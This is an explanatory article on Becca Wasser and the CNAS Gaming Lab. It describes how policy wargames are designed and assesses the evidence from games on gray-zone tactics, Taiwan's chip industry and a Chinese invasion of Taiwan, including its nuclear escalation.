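# Becca Wasser and the CNAS Gaming Lab: wargames as a tool for policy on emerging technology

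## Becca Wasser, the Gaming Lab and how a policy wargame works

Becca Wasser is a defense analyst who designs wargames, structured exercises in which people make decisions for opposing sides in an imagined conflict and then face the consequences. She joined the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, in 2020, helped found its Gaming Lab that autumn and later led it, before moving to Bloomberg Economics. The lab runs unclassified games for officials, legislators, researchers and occasionally the public. Its best-known games cover a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, the escalation of such a war (in intensity or scope, up to the use of nuclear weapons), and the contest over semiconductors. CNAS has based recommendations to the Pentagon and Congress on these games. How far a game can support such recommendations depends a good deal on its design, who plays it and who funds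 it.

### What happens in a game

In the Washington Institute's *Alumni Spotlight* (2025), Wasser defined a game as a group of people "making choices and having to live with the consequences" in an artificial environment. The designers decide almost everything except the players' choices. They start by writing a scenario that sets out how the crisis began, what forces each side has and what each side wants.

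In *Bad Blood*, Pettyjohn, Wasser and Metrick (2023) describe a wargame that CNAS prepared for a committee of the House of Representatives. In 2027 China demands immediate talks on unification, Taiwan refuses, and China mobilizes; play starts on the eve of the invasion. CNAS picked 2027 so that it could project both sides' forces realistically, and the three analysts stress that they did not pick it because they believe China is preparing an attack for that year. Players also have to work within the designers' assumptions. In this game, the designers assumed that the Pentagon had already invested in missiles, base defenses and dispersed bases, work that was far from finished in 2023.

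The players then divide into teams. By convention, Blue plays the United States, Red plays its adversary (usually China), and Green, if there is one, plays a third party such as Taiwan. In *Bad Blood*, the members of Congress were all on Blue, advising a fictional president as the National Security Council would, while two CNAS analysts played the Chinese leadership.

A wargame proceeds in moves, each representing a period of time. In *Bad Blood*, Blue chose a diplomatic approach and picked military and economic strategies from a short menu, with CNAS staff available to advise. Each move covered three days of war, and the session had time for two moves. Sometimes the designers make a move themselves to reach the decision they want to study. For CNAS's *Over the Brink* (2024), a study of nuclear escalation in a long war, the organizers scripted a Chinese nuclear strike at the end of the first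 move and then let both teams play freely for two or three turns. Researchers can learn something from such a game about American responses to a strike, but not whether China would launch one.

Between moves, the organizers adjudicate, which means they decide what each team's actions achieved. They may use fixed rules, computer models, expert judgment or a mixture. For the fighting in *Bad Blood*, CNAS used deterministic models, which give the same result whenever the inputs are the same. For economic pressure, it built a simple stochastic model, in which chance plays a part. Chris Dougherty, who founded the lab with Wasser, said in a podcast interview that players sometimes object to how a game represents a particular weapon. The organizers usually discuss the objection and then change the model, according to *Like Your Brain Has Just Gone to the Gym* (Dougherty, Wasser and Gilliam, 2020).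 This brings the players' expertise into the game but makes it less consistent, since two groups playing the same game may end up playing under different rules.

The session ends with a debrief, which defense analysts call a hot wash, where the players go over what they did and why. Wasser recalled that at the hot wash after one online series, a well-known veteran of the field said, "I feel like my brain has just gone to the gym." She took the remark as a sign that the lab was doing something right. It is a fair test of teaching, but it gives little evidence of whether the players reached correct conclusions. Analysts assess that afterwards, when they go through the record and write it up.

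Wargames don't always produce what their designers hoped for. Dougherty used games to look for what he called a new American way of war, but found that officers and officials with twenty or thirty years of experience in the old one kept reproducing it. They would first suppress the enemy's air defenses and then proceed step by step, much as in the Gulf War. He admitted that he was tempted to steer such players toward the intended approach, but recognized that the exercise would then no longer be reasonably unbiased.

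CNAS often calls its wargames tabletop exercises, or TTXs, and uses the two terms more or less interchangeably. Strictly, a tabletop exercise is shorter and more discussion-based than a wargame, with teams choosing among strategies and the organizers reporting the results.

### Neither a simulation nor a forecast

Wargames are used to study people's decisions, so they need human players. In a computer simulation of a war, by contrast, analysts enter the forces and the rules, and the software computes an outcome without any players, thousands of times if needed. Michaels and Gómez (2024), in *A Million People Play This Video Wargame. So Does the Pentagon*, report the worry that users of digital wargames cannot see the underlying algorithms. They quote Wasser's complaint that the software "takes some of the human decision-making element away."

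Wargames and computer modeling can still be used together. In the 2020 interview, Dougherty said that a company called Group W did computer modeling after many CNAS games to check that an insight was not the result of luck or one player's random choice. Group W's modelers helped design the games and watched them being played, so they knew which questions mattered. Dougherty wanted this to become normal practice but admitted that it was not. He said modelers and gamers had at times clashed, and when Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, wrote a memo on reviving wargaming in the Pentagon, some modelers questioned whether games were a valid form of analysis.

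The difference between a wargame and a forecast matters more for policy, and it is easier to forget once a game is reported in a newspaper or discussed at a hearing. Pettyjohn and colleagues call the results of tabletop exercises indicative rather than predictive. Indicative results show what could happen and why, but not how likely it is. CNAS played *Bad Blood* from start to finish only once, so the three analysts described its insights as preliminary. They firmly recommended only what other exercises and existing analysis also supported.

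### Wasser's career and the lab

Wasser worked on the Middle East before moving into wargaming. After a master's degree at Georgetown University, Wasser was a research assistant at the Washington Institute, then a research analyst at the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), in a post that was split between Washington and Bahrain and included work on its big security conferences. At the RAND Corporation, a research organization that does much of its work for the US government, Wasser became a senior policy analyst and designed and led wargames for the Defense Department and the Army, according to CNAS's June 2020 announcement of Wasser's appointment. Wasser later credited RAND with supplying the technical depth and CNAS with the habit of explaining such work to people outside the military. Wasser also taught an undergraduate course on wargaming as an adjunct at Georgetown.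 *Becca Wasser*, a career profile on The Org, dates that post from October 2017 to July 2024.

CNAS launched the Gaming Lab on October 14, 2020, four months after Wasser arrived, with Dougherty and Wasser as co-leads. CNAS staff had already run games on Chinese economic coercion, measures short of war and new ways of fighting a great power. In the interview that December, Dougherty said the lab was meant to work out new ideas, help people understand problems by living through them instead of reading about them, and train the next generation of designers and players. He also credited Ed McGrady, an adjunct with thirty years in the field, with stopping bad designs early by remembering when something similar had failed.

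Wasser was still co-lead in May 2022, when CNAS's *Wargame offers lessons for Defense Department* (2022) appeared. By October, CNAS (2022) described Wasser, newly a senior fellow, as the person who "co-established and now leads" the lab. Dougherty has since left CNAS. In November 2024, CNAS announced that Wasser would also be deputy director of the Defense Program, which includes the lab. Wasser also served on the staff of the congressionally appointed Commission on the National Defense Strategy and wrote key sections of its report.

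Wasser moved to Bloomberg in late 2025 or at the very start of 2026. The Washington Institute's profile lists Wasser at CNAS in August 2025, but by January 15, 2026, a CNAS notice for the *Defense & Aerospace Air Power Podcast* (2026) introduced Wasser as the head of defense research at Bloomberg Economics. Wasser remains an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS, and CNAS's *U.S. Missile Stockpiles Under Pressure* (2026) still listed that title in July.

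It is less clear who runs the lab now. CNAS's undated page for the lab lists Wasser as lead and names no successor. Stacie Pettyjohn, who came from RAND in 2021, has overall charge of the department as director of the Defense Program. The other regular staff listed are Carlton Haelig, a fellow who arrived in late 2024, and two research assistants, Philip Sheers and Molly Campbell. Most of the people listed are adjuncts and board members, including Work and several retired admirals and generals.

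CNAS sorts the lab's output into three kinds:

- Operational wargames, about how military forces would fight a campaign. *Dangerous Straits*, a 2022 game about an invasion of Taiwan, is an example.
- Strategy games, about how states use diplomatic, economic, informational and military tools together, often short of war. In *When the Chips Are Down*, players dealt with Chinese pressure on Taiwan's semiconductor industry.
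- Expert elicitation exercises, in which the organizers use a scenario mainly to draw out what specialists know. In *Locked Horns*, they asked what economic measures would do to China, the United States and the world economy during a war over Taiwan.

CNAS sorts its wargames loosely. It lists *Bad Blood* as an operational wargame, though the players weighed sanctions and diplomacy as well as missiles, and the organizers called it a tabletop exercise. In 2020 Wasser spoke of deliberately combining the operational and strategic levels so that players would face the full range of decisions they would have to make in a real crisis.

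### Why the games are unclassified

The Pentagon also runs wargames, many of them secret. The lab's games are all unclassified, which gives it more freedom to choose subjects. Wasser said the lab used this freedom to push its scenarios beyond the "canonical" ones that defense officials play repeatedly. As a result, players more often disputed the premise instead of playing, which wargamers call fighting the scenario. Wasser attributed some of this to unfamiliarity, which the lab found fairly easy to overcome.

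Open games can also include a wider range of players. In late 2020 Dougherty was planning a game for January 2021 with American and Taiwanese players from foreign and finance ministries as well as defense. He explained that US officials find it hard to work directly with Taiwan's government, and he thought the two sides had different expectations of how a crisis would unfold. CNAS can also publish what happened in an open game, so outsiders can dispute it.

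The designers, however, have to work without secret information on what weapons can do and what each side plans. This gap is widest on nuclear questions. CNAS acknowledges in *Over the Brink* that almost nothing is public about how many tactical nuclear warheads China has, and that much of Chinese strategy is unclear. Its designers therefore had to base Red's nuclear options on hypotheses about how China might use such weapons. A classified game would still involve guesswork about Chinese intentions, but probably less about the arsenal.

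### Finding the players

A game draws on what its players know, so a narrow group of players limits what it can explore. Wasser argued in 2020 that people with different experience would see a problem differently from those who had spent years in the same policy offices, and that finding them took work. The lab asked for recommendations, cold-called offices, and wrote to people whose unfamiliar names it saw on published articles. Wasser wanted newcomers to keep coming back, because a first-time player may know the subject well but be too unsure of the format to speak up.

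Dougherty's account of how he selected players is slightly at odds with this. He welcomed contrarians who challenged a game's assumptions, but avoided people likely to resist constantly. Any organizer of a day-long game would do the same, but it means that some of the people least convinced by a scenario never get to play it.

The pandemic had by then moved the games online. Teams submitted their moves as slide decks, files got lost, and Dougherty found it very hard to adjudicate openly enough for players to follow what had happened to their forces. But the organizers could now tamper with messages between teammates, which he considered a good imitation of what American forces would face against China or Russia.

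Wasser also announced Game On, a training project due to start in 2021 that would teach younger national security analysts what gaming is and how to get policy insights from it. Such training was needed. *Forging Wargamers* (Bae, 2022), a collection on wargaming education, begins with the complaint that the field has no established route from novice to master, which leaves sponsors ill-informed and standards unreliable.

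Involving serving officials is a separate difficulty, because in 2025 the Pentagon restricted its staff's participation in think-tank events. CNAS lists an item headed "Pentagon Thrown into Confusion over Think Tank Ban" among Wasser's publications and news. Such a restriction could harm a game more than a lecture, since a game needs players who know from the inside how the department makes decisions. It is unclear how many players the lab has lost as a result.

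### Who pays

The sponsors differ from game to game. NBC's *Meet the Press* was the partner for *Dangerous Straits*, and the network made a half-hour episode from a day of filming. The summary in CNAS's *Dangerous Straits* (2022) describes the partnership but not who paid for the game. *Bad Blood* had a client, the House Select Committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, whose members also played Blue and were the audience for the recommendations. CNAS lists the game as prepared for the committee and mentions no fee.

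CNAS states that the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), the part of the Pentagon that deals with weapons of mass destruction, funded its nuclear wargame study *Over the Brink*. That study built on *Avoiding the Brink* (2023), a CNAS report written by Pettyjohn and Hannah Dennis, not Wasser. CNAS names no funder in its summary of the earlier study. DTRA plausibly funded that one too, given its subject and the agency's funding of the sequel, but this is an inference.

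In its *FY22-FY26 Strategic Trends Division Broad Agency Announcement* (2022), a standing call for research proposals, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) asks for independently produced reports and accepts a tabletop exercise as one way to produce the analysis in them. Researchers propose the question and the method and write the findings, but the agency promises "guidance and direction" throughout a project to make sure the work meets its needs. An award notice under the same call, reproduced by the contracts website SamSearch (2024), records about $233,000 to CNAS on September 26, 2024. *Over the Brink* had come out the month before, so the money was presumably for something else.

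## Games about competition short of war: the gray-zone card game and the semiconductor game

States often put pressure on each other without fighting, through sanctions, propaganda, cyberattacks or the purchase of important companies. Analysts use the term "gray zone" for hostile action that stays below the level that would provoke open war. Designing a game about such action is harder than designing one about a battle. Wargamers have widely accepted rules for deciding who wins an engagement, but many doubt that anyone can write comparable rules for how a propaganda campaign affects a government over three years. Wasser worked on this problem twice, at RAND with a card game about Russia and the Balkans, and at CNAS with a game about Taiwan's chip industry. In both cases, separating what the players discovered from what the designers had already written into the rules takes some care.

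### The RAND card game

RAND built the card game for the US Army. Wasser, Oberholtzer and colleagues explain how they designed it in *Gaming Gray Zone Tactics* (2019). They define gray-zone tactics as ambiguous political, economic, informational or military actions, aimed mainly at public opinion, that a state uses to advance its interests while avoiding retaliation, escalation or intervention by others. They treat the gray zone as a type of tactic rather than a separate type of conflict because they consider this approach more coherent and more useful to policymakers.

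Most political games are free-form, meaning that experts play the countries and other experts decide what happens. The RAND designers knew from experience that this format led to inconsistent rulings and unfocused discussion. They thought they could do better because most gray-zone tactics are old. The American diplomat George Kennan lectured on "measures short of war" in 1946, and researchers have studied many of them since. The designers could therefore turn the evidence on each tactic into a simple rule, even though nobody agreed on what the gray zone as a whole was.

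The designers developed the card game in three stages. They began with matrix games, in which one team argues that its action would work, the others argue that it would not, and an umpire sets the odds based on the quality of the arguments and rolls a die. For example, if the Russian team tried to hack voting machines in a French election, its opponents might point to France's widespread use of paper ballots. These games produced a long list of plausible actions and reasons they might fail. But players tended to flounder when they could act anywhere in Europe, and umpires ruled inconsistently, sometimes within a single game. The designers then tried a menu of actions with rules of thumb for the odds, but still found too much variation. For the final version, they fixed the rules and printed them on cards.

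They also narrowed the map to ten Balkan countries, and Red (here Russia) picks three of them to target. Green plays all of Europe, including NATO and the European Union. The designers considered handling Europe with automatic rules instead of players, but they wanted to see what Europeans and Americans could each do, and whether Russia could divide them.

Time was harder to represent, because many gray-zone tactics produce results slowly, while others are urgent responses to events, and an ordinary board shows only the current move. The designers therefore used a timeline as the main board. Each target country has one track for actions that last a year and another for actions that last three months. Teams can change their long-term actions only at set points, which represents bureaucratic inertia.

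The designers included some actions in the card decks that fell outside their own definition of gray-zone tactics, such as economic sanctions and police training, because they wanted to see which combinations worked best. They did not build a detailed model of combat. They planned to stop the game if a team started a war, but did not tell the players this to avoid influencing them.

Each Balkan country has four scores, running from −2 to +2. Orientation measures how far the public and the elite favor Russian or Western policies, and governance measures how well public institutions provide services and order. The other two scores measure economic dependence on Russia and freedom of the media. The designers set the starting values from published indexes, such as the World Bank's governance indicators, and had regional experts check them. Two other trackers show NATO's unity and the stability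 of the Russian regime. The designers included the regime's stability because they found that Red needed something to lose, although destabilizing Russia was not a Western goal in the game.

The card "Build Partner Capacity: Conventional Military" shows how these parts fit together. Suppose Blue plays it on Bosnia and explains whom it will train and why. Bosnia's governance score determines which table of odds applies, because better-run governments make better use of such help. Its orientation score then shifts the odds, since training works better when both governments want the same thing. The details of Blue's explanation don't affect the odds. If the action succeeds, Bosnia's governance score goes up. The organizers update the scores only after resolving every card, so if Red successfully stirs up unrest in the same turn, the two effects may cancel out. The new scores feed into the odds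 for the next turn.

An action's baseline chance of success ranges from 5 to 40 percent. Players can improve their chances through preparation, such as collecting compromising material on a journalist before trying to discredit them. They lay covert actions face down, so opponents know something is going on but not what, and the chance of exposure depends partly on the strength of the target country's institutions. The designers settled elections by a random draw that foreign meddling could affect only slightly, because they had found no conclusive evidence that Russian interference had ever changed a result.

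Wasser and colleagues claim only that their rules fit the research literature and the experts' understanding, not that the rules are correct. They warn that errors can compound because one score affects another. As in the CNAS games, players could get a rule changed during play. This check was useful but limited, because the players were RAND's own experts and specialists' views had already shaped the odds.

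Pettyjohn and Wasser presented conclusions from the project to a military audience in February 2020. According to NSI's summary, *Gaming Gray Zone Tactics* (2020), Pettyjohn said that Russia's success depends largely on how vulnerable the target country is, and that state fragility and polarization are signs of vulnerability. Wasser advised NATO to make target countries more resilient, since threats to retaliate against nonviolent tactics are not credible. She also suggested that the West might be winning the competition without realizing it.

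The point about fragile states is sensible, but the evidence for it comes from the historical cases behind the rules. The final card game could not have tested it, because the designers had written it into the odds. The game is better evidence about players' choices, such as which tactics Red combined and how well Blue and Green coordinated.

Wasser and colleagues suggested that future versions split Green into several European teams, add the Black Sea region and lengthen the turns, since few games had covered more than three years. They also proposed versions about Iran in the Middle East and China in the East China Sea. For other scenarios, they recommended reusing the general design and the process of alternating research with play, but not the exact rules.

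### How the semiconductor game worked

Wasser's next game about competition short of war was about China and the supply of chips. CNAS ran it online in April 2021 with 30 players from government, industry and civil society. Wasser wrote it up in *When the Chips Are Down* (2022) with Martijn Rasser, then the director of CNAS's technology program, and Hannah Kelley, a research assistant. They wanted to know how China might gain control over Taiwan's semiconductor industry without starting a war, and what the United States and Taiwan could do about it. Wasser told the *New York Times* that most wargames about China focused on conventional military threats and neglected the many other ways to put pressure on Taiwan (Barnes, 2022, *How the Computer Chip Shortage Could Incite a U.S. Conflict With China*).

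Taiwan had 92 percent of the world's capacity to make the most advanced chips, according to the announcement from CNAS (2022). Nearly all of that belonged to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips that other companies design.

The scenario begins in January 2025. China has been trying to make its own advanced chips and the United States has been subsidizing new factories, but both still depend on Taiwan. After a political crisis over American support for the island, three TSMC plants stop production because the code they use to make leading-edge chips has been corrupted. Nobody knows whether a software failure or a cyberattack corrupted it. The plants stay shut for two months, and the world runs short of advanced chips.

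Blue played an American interagency task force, while Red and Green played coordinating committees in Beijing and Taipei. All three received the same scenario but different objectives, which CNAS wrote to reflect each country's interests. They played four moves of a year each, ending in 2029. For every move a team had to name an action, a target and the effect it wanted. CNAS tracked the results with five indices:

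- Public sentiment: support for the government and its leaders.
- Technology levels: how much technology a country uses.
- Health: the finances of the companies located in a country.
- Output: the number of chips made in a year.
- Demand: the number of chips that customers need and want.

The indices were based on a simplified model of the industry, which divided the world into China, the United States, Taiwan and everyone else. It covered chip design, memory chips, factories and customers. It gave particular weight to ASML, a Dutch company that makes chipmaking machines, and to Japanese photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals used in printing circuits.

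CNAS's example of a move is a Chinese cyberattack (the action) on the air filtration at a TSMC plant in Hsinchu (the target), meant to stop the production of 2-nanometer chips (the effect). CNAS staff would use the rules they had written while building the model to decide whether such an attack worked. Going by the definitions of the indices, a successful attack would reduce Taiwan's output and hurt TSMC's finances without changing demand for chips. If the shortage also damaged public sentiment in Taiwan, Green would have fewer resources in the next move, because CNAS linked a team's resources to its public support.

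Teams could act alone or together. CNAS gave joint actions a better chance of success, partly because partners pool their resources and partly because measures such as sanctions work better when several countries adopt them. Random events brought in governments and other actors that no team represented. At the end of each year, CNAS told the players a story of what had happened, and they planned their next move.

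CNAS ran the game only once, with the same players throughout, and supplemented the results with research on how the three countries actually behave. Later that year, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, published *Shadow Risk*, which describes 20 simulations of Chinese gray-zone campaigns. All the teams playing the United States put off the risk by choosing long-term measures such as arms sales over a response to the immediate crisis. That pattern is unlikely to be the result of one unusual group of players, which could explain any pattern in the CNAS game.

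### Where the four insights came from

Wasser, Rasser and Kelley drew four insights from the game, and they rest on rather different evidence.

They concluded that Taiwan wants to remain the dominant chipmaker to keep its "silicon shield", the protection it gets from being too important to attack or abandon. Green played that way, trying to make both the United States and China more dependent on TSMC and to give European countries a stake in the industry. Zafar's *TSMC Chip Production Disrupted For Two Months In Imaginary Simulation Studying Competition* quotes the three analysts' comparison of Taiwan with the Persian Gulf states, which gave the United States access to energy in return for protection. But the idea of a silicon shield was familiar before the game, and Green was following objectives that CNAS had written. Its play therefore shows how a Taiwanese government might pursue this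 strategy, but is weak evidence that the real one would.

They also concluded that China is likely to use a mixture of economic, political, informational and military pressure to gain control over Taiwan's chip industry. The game could not show that this is likely, because CNAS had set out to study Chinese pressure below the threshold of war, but the particular mixture came from play. Red offered access to Chinese markets with conditions attached, recruited foreign talent, subsidized joint research, and bought stakes in TSMC and ASML. It kept up restrictions on Taiwan's farm exports and tourism, and sometimes used military moves to distract from its long-term plan.

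*In the Taiwan Strait, Semiconductors are Secondary* (2022), published by the Global Taiwan Institute, a think tank in Washington, argues that Wasser, Rasser and Kelley never explain how such pressure would give China control of the industry. China's record is also mixed. Its economic punishment of Australia backfired, and years of pressure on Taiwan did not stop Tsai Ing-wen, whom Beijing opposed, from winning two presidential elections by large margins. Gray-zone pressure also works only if people in Taiwan eventually make the decisions Beijing wants. This objection is serious. Buying a stake in TSMC is a concrete mechanism, but a sale on that scale would presumably need Taiwan's consent.

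More broadly, the institute objects that chips are a secondary reason for China's interest in Taiwan. Beijing wanted the island long before TSMC existed, and Xi Jinping would almost certainly not accept Taiwan's permanent separation in return for a reliable supply of chips. The game could not have settled this because four of its five indices measured technology or the chip business, which gave the players good reason to treat chips as the prize.

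The third insight depended the most on the players. The three analysts wrote that the United States and Taiwan disagree about how to secure the supply of chips, and that China can exploit the disagreement. Blue had assumed that Green would go along with its plans. When Blue tried to bring Taiwanese engineers to safety in America, Green resisted because it feared a brain drain. Blue also negotiated for shared technology and for leading-edge factories outside Taiwan, but the talks failed and damaged relations. CNAS had given the teams different objectives, so some friction was to be expected. Still, Blue's surprise is informative because a real task force in Washington could easily make the same assumption.

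The last insight was that neither the United States nor Taiwan can stop Chinese coercion by acting alone. Wasser told Barnes that whatever the United States tried by itself in the game "really fell flat", and that there were real examples of this. CNAS's designers had good reasons to write rules that favored joint action, but the failure of solo moves therefore partly reflects their assumptions. The game also provides little evidence on whether a wider coalition would do better, because Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea had no teams.

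CNAS made five recommendations to the White House and Congress. In its announcement, it highlighted better planning across US agencies for gray-zone tactics, a focus on areas where Washington and Taipei already agree, and more talks with other governments and companies in the chip business. The advice to look for common ground with Taiwan follows most directly from the game. Zafar also lists contingency plans and developing intellectual property, and reports that CNAS wanted American chip companies to coordinate their research. The proposal for companies seems to come more from background research, since no team played a company.

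RAND's later study, *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability*, is gloomier about contingency plans. It argues that without earlier investment in factories elsewhere, the United States would generally have no good options if China took over Taiwan, whether peacefully or by force. If so, planning can achieve little unless TSMC or its competitors also build outside Taiwan, which Green refused to accept in the game.

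### The scenario and the real chip supply

Later events closely resembled the background to CNAS's scenario. Congress passed the CHIPS Act, a package of about $50 billion for American chipmaking, in 2022, and Washington tightened its restrictions on China. TSMC still made more than 90 percent of the most advanced chips by August 2025, according to The Economist's *The world’s biggest chipmaker needs to move beyond Taiwan* (2025). But the scenario's two-month shutdown did not happen, and TSMC reported record profits in July 2025.

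The shortage that did develop came from demand exceeding output, without any attack on a factory. CNAS (2026), a study of the market for AI computing published in May, found that company leaders consistently named AI chip manufacturing capacity as the main limit on their expansion. An executive at Broadcom, which designs Google's AI chips, said TSMC was reaching its production limits.

Electricity was another worry in 2026. Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of Intel, warned that a disruption of Taiwan's energy supply could devastate the world economy, while Taiwan's economic ministry said the supply chain was resilient, according to Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026). CNAS did not list energy among the components of its model. TSMC used 8 percent of Taiwan's electricity in 2023, and the research firm S&P Global estimates that this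 share could approach a quarter by 2030.

Some of Red's tactics clearly resemble what Taiwan says China does. Taiwan's National Security Bureau says China uses front companies, recruitment schemes and covert channels to poach engineers and obtain restricted equipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *China intensifies efforts to poach semiconductor talent from Taiwan, claims report*. But the bureau says China wants to get around export restrictions, which is a narrower aim than controlling the industry or the island.

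The game was least accurate about new factories. Because talks between Blue and Green failed, Wasser, Rasser and Kelley advised Americans to "temper expectations" about Taiwan agreeing to spread its most advanced production around the world. TSMC has since committed $165 billion to Arizona, where it plans six leading-edge factories that could eventually hold up to a third of its most advanced capacity. Part of Green's position has survived, since TSMC intends to keep its overseas plants at least one generation behind and nearly all its research will stay in Taiwan.

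One likely reason for the miss is that TSMC was not a player. Governments did the bargaining, and the game treated the company as a target and a set of numbers. But TSMC had its own reasons to expand. Its finance chief, Wendell Huang, told Michigan Public (2025) that 70 percent of its revenue came from the United States and that most of those customers wanted advanced technology. Land, power and engineers were also getting scarce in Taiwan. President Trump then threatened tariffs, and TSMC added $100 billion to its plans for Arizona, so at least on this question, American pressure without partners did not fail.

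The argument in the headline of The Economist's article is the publication's own, although CNAS lists the article on its website as "By Becca Wasser". Wasser contributed the observation that Taiwan faces a difficult balance between keeping enough of TSMC at home to remain strategically indispensable and accommodating allies who want to depend on it less. Rasser had gone further in 2022, telling Barnes that chipmaking would have to disperse out of Taiwan in the long run, in exchange for stronger security guarantees for the island.

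Wasser's position is close to Green's dilemma in the game, which Taiwan has not yet had to resolve. TSMC's investments in America have led some analysts to question whether chips alone can still deter China, according to CSET's *Taiwan’s Flagship Chip Maker Charts a Future Beyond Taiwan* (2026). But David Feith, a former National Security Council official, said in Taipei in June 2026 that Taiwan's place in the AI supply chain was irreplaceable for the foreseeable future (Fan, *Taiwan’s global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*, 2026). He was more concerned that Taiwan might spend too little on its own defense.

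## Games about a war over Taiwan: weapons, escalation and advice to Congress

In the semiconductor game, China tried to gain control of Taiwan's chip industry without fighting. CNAS also ran several games about an open invasion. Its main conclusions from them were that neither side would win quickly, that the war could turn nuclear, and that the United States would run short of important missiles within days. The evidence for these conclusions is uneven, partly because the designers had built some of them into the games.

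### A televised war with no quick winner

In *Dangerous Straits*, China invades Taiwan in 2027 after a new government in Taipei seeks to declare permanent independence. The Blue team, led by Michèle Flournoy, the chair of CNAS's board, played American defense officials. Its other players included Mike Holmes, a retired general who had run the Air Force's Air Combat Command, and two members of the House Armed Services Committee, Mike Gallagher and Mikie Sherrill. The Red team, led by Joel Wuthnow of the National Defense University, played the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces.

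Wasser was also on Red, according to CNAS (2022), while Pettyjohn headed the white cell, the group that runs and adjudicates a game. Wasser then wrote the report with Pettyjohn and with Dougherty, who had played on Blue. They knew first-hand why each team acted as it did, but Wasser and Dougherty were also assessing decisions they had helped to make.

The teams played three rounds, representing perhaps several weeks of combat, according to Air Force Magazine's *In CNAS-Led Taiwan Wargame, No Air Superiority, No Quick Win*. Red opened by seizing Taiwan's outer islands and attacking American bases in Japan, Guam and the Mariana Islands. Blue dispersed its forces around the region and mainly struck ports and ships, avoiding targets deep inside China. Neither side gained control of the air. Red then hit Australian air bases and fuel depots, and later bases in Hawaii and Alaska. By the end, Red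 held Taipei and much of northern Taiwan but had lost many ships and aircraft, and a ground war was about to begin.

Wasser said afterwards that no one felt they had won or lost, which suggested to CNAS that a real war could be long. But play stopped before the ground war, so the game is better evidence that a quick Chinese victory would be difficult than that the war would drag on. Holmes drew the narrower lesson, saying that getting a large force across the strait against determined opposition was "a giant effort", even with China's advantages. Clinton Hinote, then the general in charge of Air Force strategy, said the game "rhymes" with much of what the Air Force saw in its own, more detailed wargames. That is useful support, though outsiders can't examine those games.

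The experts disagreed about Red's opening attack. Flournoy called the strikes on bases in allied countries a strategic blunder because they practically guaranteed that Japan and Australia would join the war. Holmes had expected China to persuade other countries to stay out. David Deptula, a retired general who once worked on plans for defending Taiwan, found Red's early aggression unrealistic. Wuthnow replied that Red had assumed Japan would support the United States whatever happened, so it made sense to attack the bases while that was still relatively easy. Hinote also thought China had an incentive to strike first, as Japan did in December 1941.

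CNAS presents this as a dilemma for Beijing, which could either keep the war limited and hope that the United States stayed out, or strike first and accept a longer war. Red's choice shaped the rest of the game. If Red had spared the bases, it might have faced a smaller coalition or the same coalition with all its aircraft intact, but CNAS would have had to play the game again to find out which.

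Both teams crossed the other's red lines. When the invasion slowed, Red carried out a nuclear "test" over the Eastern Pacific to show that it could reach the United States. Blue carried on as before. Pettyjohn said her biggest surprise was how quickly the war escalated and how little Blue believed that Red would use nuclear weapons. CNAS concluded that China might brandish nuclear weapons, or stage a limited demonstration, despite its declared policy of never using them first.

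Pettyjohn and Wasser took this further in Foreign Affairs (2022), eight days after the NBC episode aired. They argued that China's leaders might be unable to accept a failed invasion without seriously harming the regime's legitimacy, and might therefore take large risks. They wrote that, from Beijing's perspective, nuclear weapons may be the most effective way to keep the United States out of the war.

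The game supports only part of that argument. Red did turn to a nuclear signal when its conventional plan stalled, but the United States was already fighting by then and kept fighting after the signal. Red's players were also experts from Washington think tanks and universities, including Wasser. Their decisions show how well-informed outsiders expect Beijing to think, and those expectations may be wrong.

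That summer Wasser also played in a Taiwan wargame that left out nuclear weapons, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). In *‘A bloody mess’ with ‘terrible loss of life’*, Insinna and Katz (2022) report that Wasser thought this "makes a ton of sense" for keeping a game manageable. But it meant that players didn't have to consider whether a conventional attack could provoke a nuclear one. This is a good reason to be careful with the results of purely conventional games, since a Blue team that doesn't fear escalation will probably attack the Chinese mainland more freely.

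### Varying the size of China's arsenal

Pettyjohn and Dennis studied the nuclear question directly in *Avoiding the Brink*, using two tabletop exercises from the summer of 2022. They planned to change China's nuclear forces between the exercises and keep most other things the same. China had about 700 warheads in the first exercise, set in 2027, and more than 1,000 in the second, set in 2030. Both arsenals included weapons of different explosive power and range.

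Both Red teams made nuclear threats at the start of the war to keep the United States out, but neither saw much advantage in an early nuclear strike, because China's conventional forces had also grown. In one exercise, Red later used a low-yield nuclear weapon against Guam in response to Blue's attacks on the Chinese mainland.

Neither side believed the other's threats. Many Blue players put what CNAS considers undue faith in "escalation dominance", the idea that the side with the stronger forces can deter its opponent from raising the level of violence. They knew that the American arsenal was larger and found it hard to believe that China would abandon its policy of no first use. Red was willing to consider a limited nuclear strike because it doubted that Blue would respond with a nuclear weapon. Together these beliefs are especially dangerous, because they lead Blue to keep attacking and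 Red to use a nuclear weapon.

Pettyjohn and Dennis also found that geography favors China. American forces are spread across the sea, allied countries, Pacific territories such as Guam, and distant states such as Hawaii, so China can escalate step by step without hitting the continental United States. Apart from the invasion force itself, most of China's important military targets are on its mainland, so Blue has fewer such steps. This finding depends more on the map than on the players, so it doesn't need many runs to be credible.

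Comparing the two arsenals would take more than two runs. If the number of warheads made no difference and any Red team had a 50 percent chance of using a nuclear weapon at some point, two runs would still produce different results half the time. The Guam strike is therefore almost no evidence about the effect of a larger arsenal, whichever exercise it came in. The designers also moved the scenario from 2027 to 2030 and could hold most, but not all, of the other factors constant. Red could already make threats and limited strikes with 700 varied warheads, so an arsenal of 1,000 may not have given it many new options.

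Pettyjohn and Dennis call their insights tentative, and a German review of strategic studies, *Ergebnisse internationaler strategischer Studien* (2023), also describes the results as preliminary. The exercises were still a reasonable way to find out what to study next. Teaching American officials about China's growing nuclear capabilities is the recommendation that depends least on the comparison, since players in both exercises underestimated the other side's willingness to act.

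In *Wargaming Nuclear Deterrence and Its Failures in a U.S.–China Conflict over Taiwan*, Cancian and Heginbotham describe a later project in which a team from CSIS and MIT added nuclear weapons to an existing game and ran it 15 times. The pressure to use these weapons was greatest when the invasion was close to a defeat that might threaten Communist Party rule. This finding fits Pettyjohn and Wasser's argument about legitimacy better than it fits the Guam strike, which Red launched in retaliation for attacks on the mainland.

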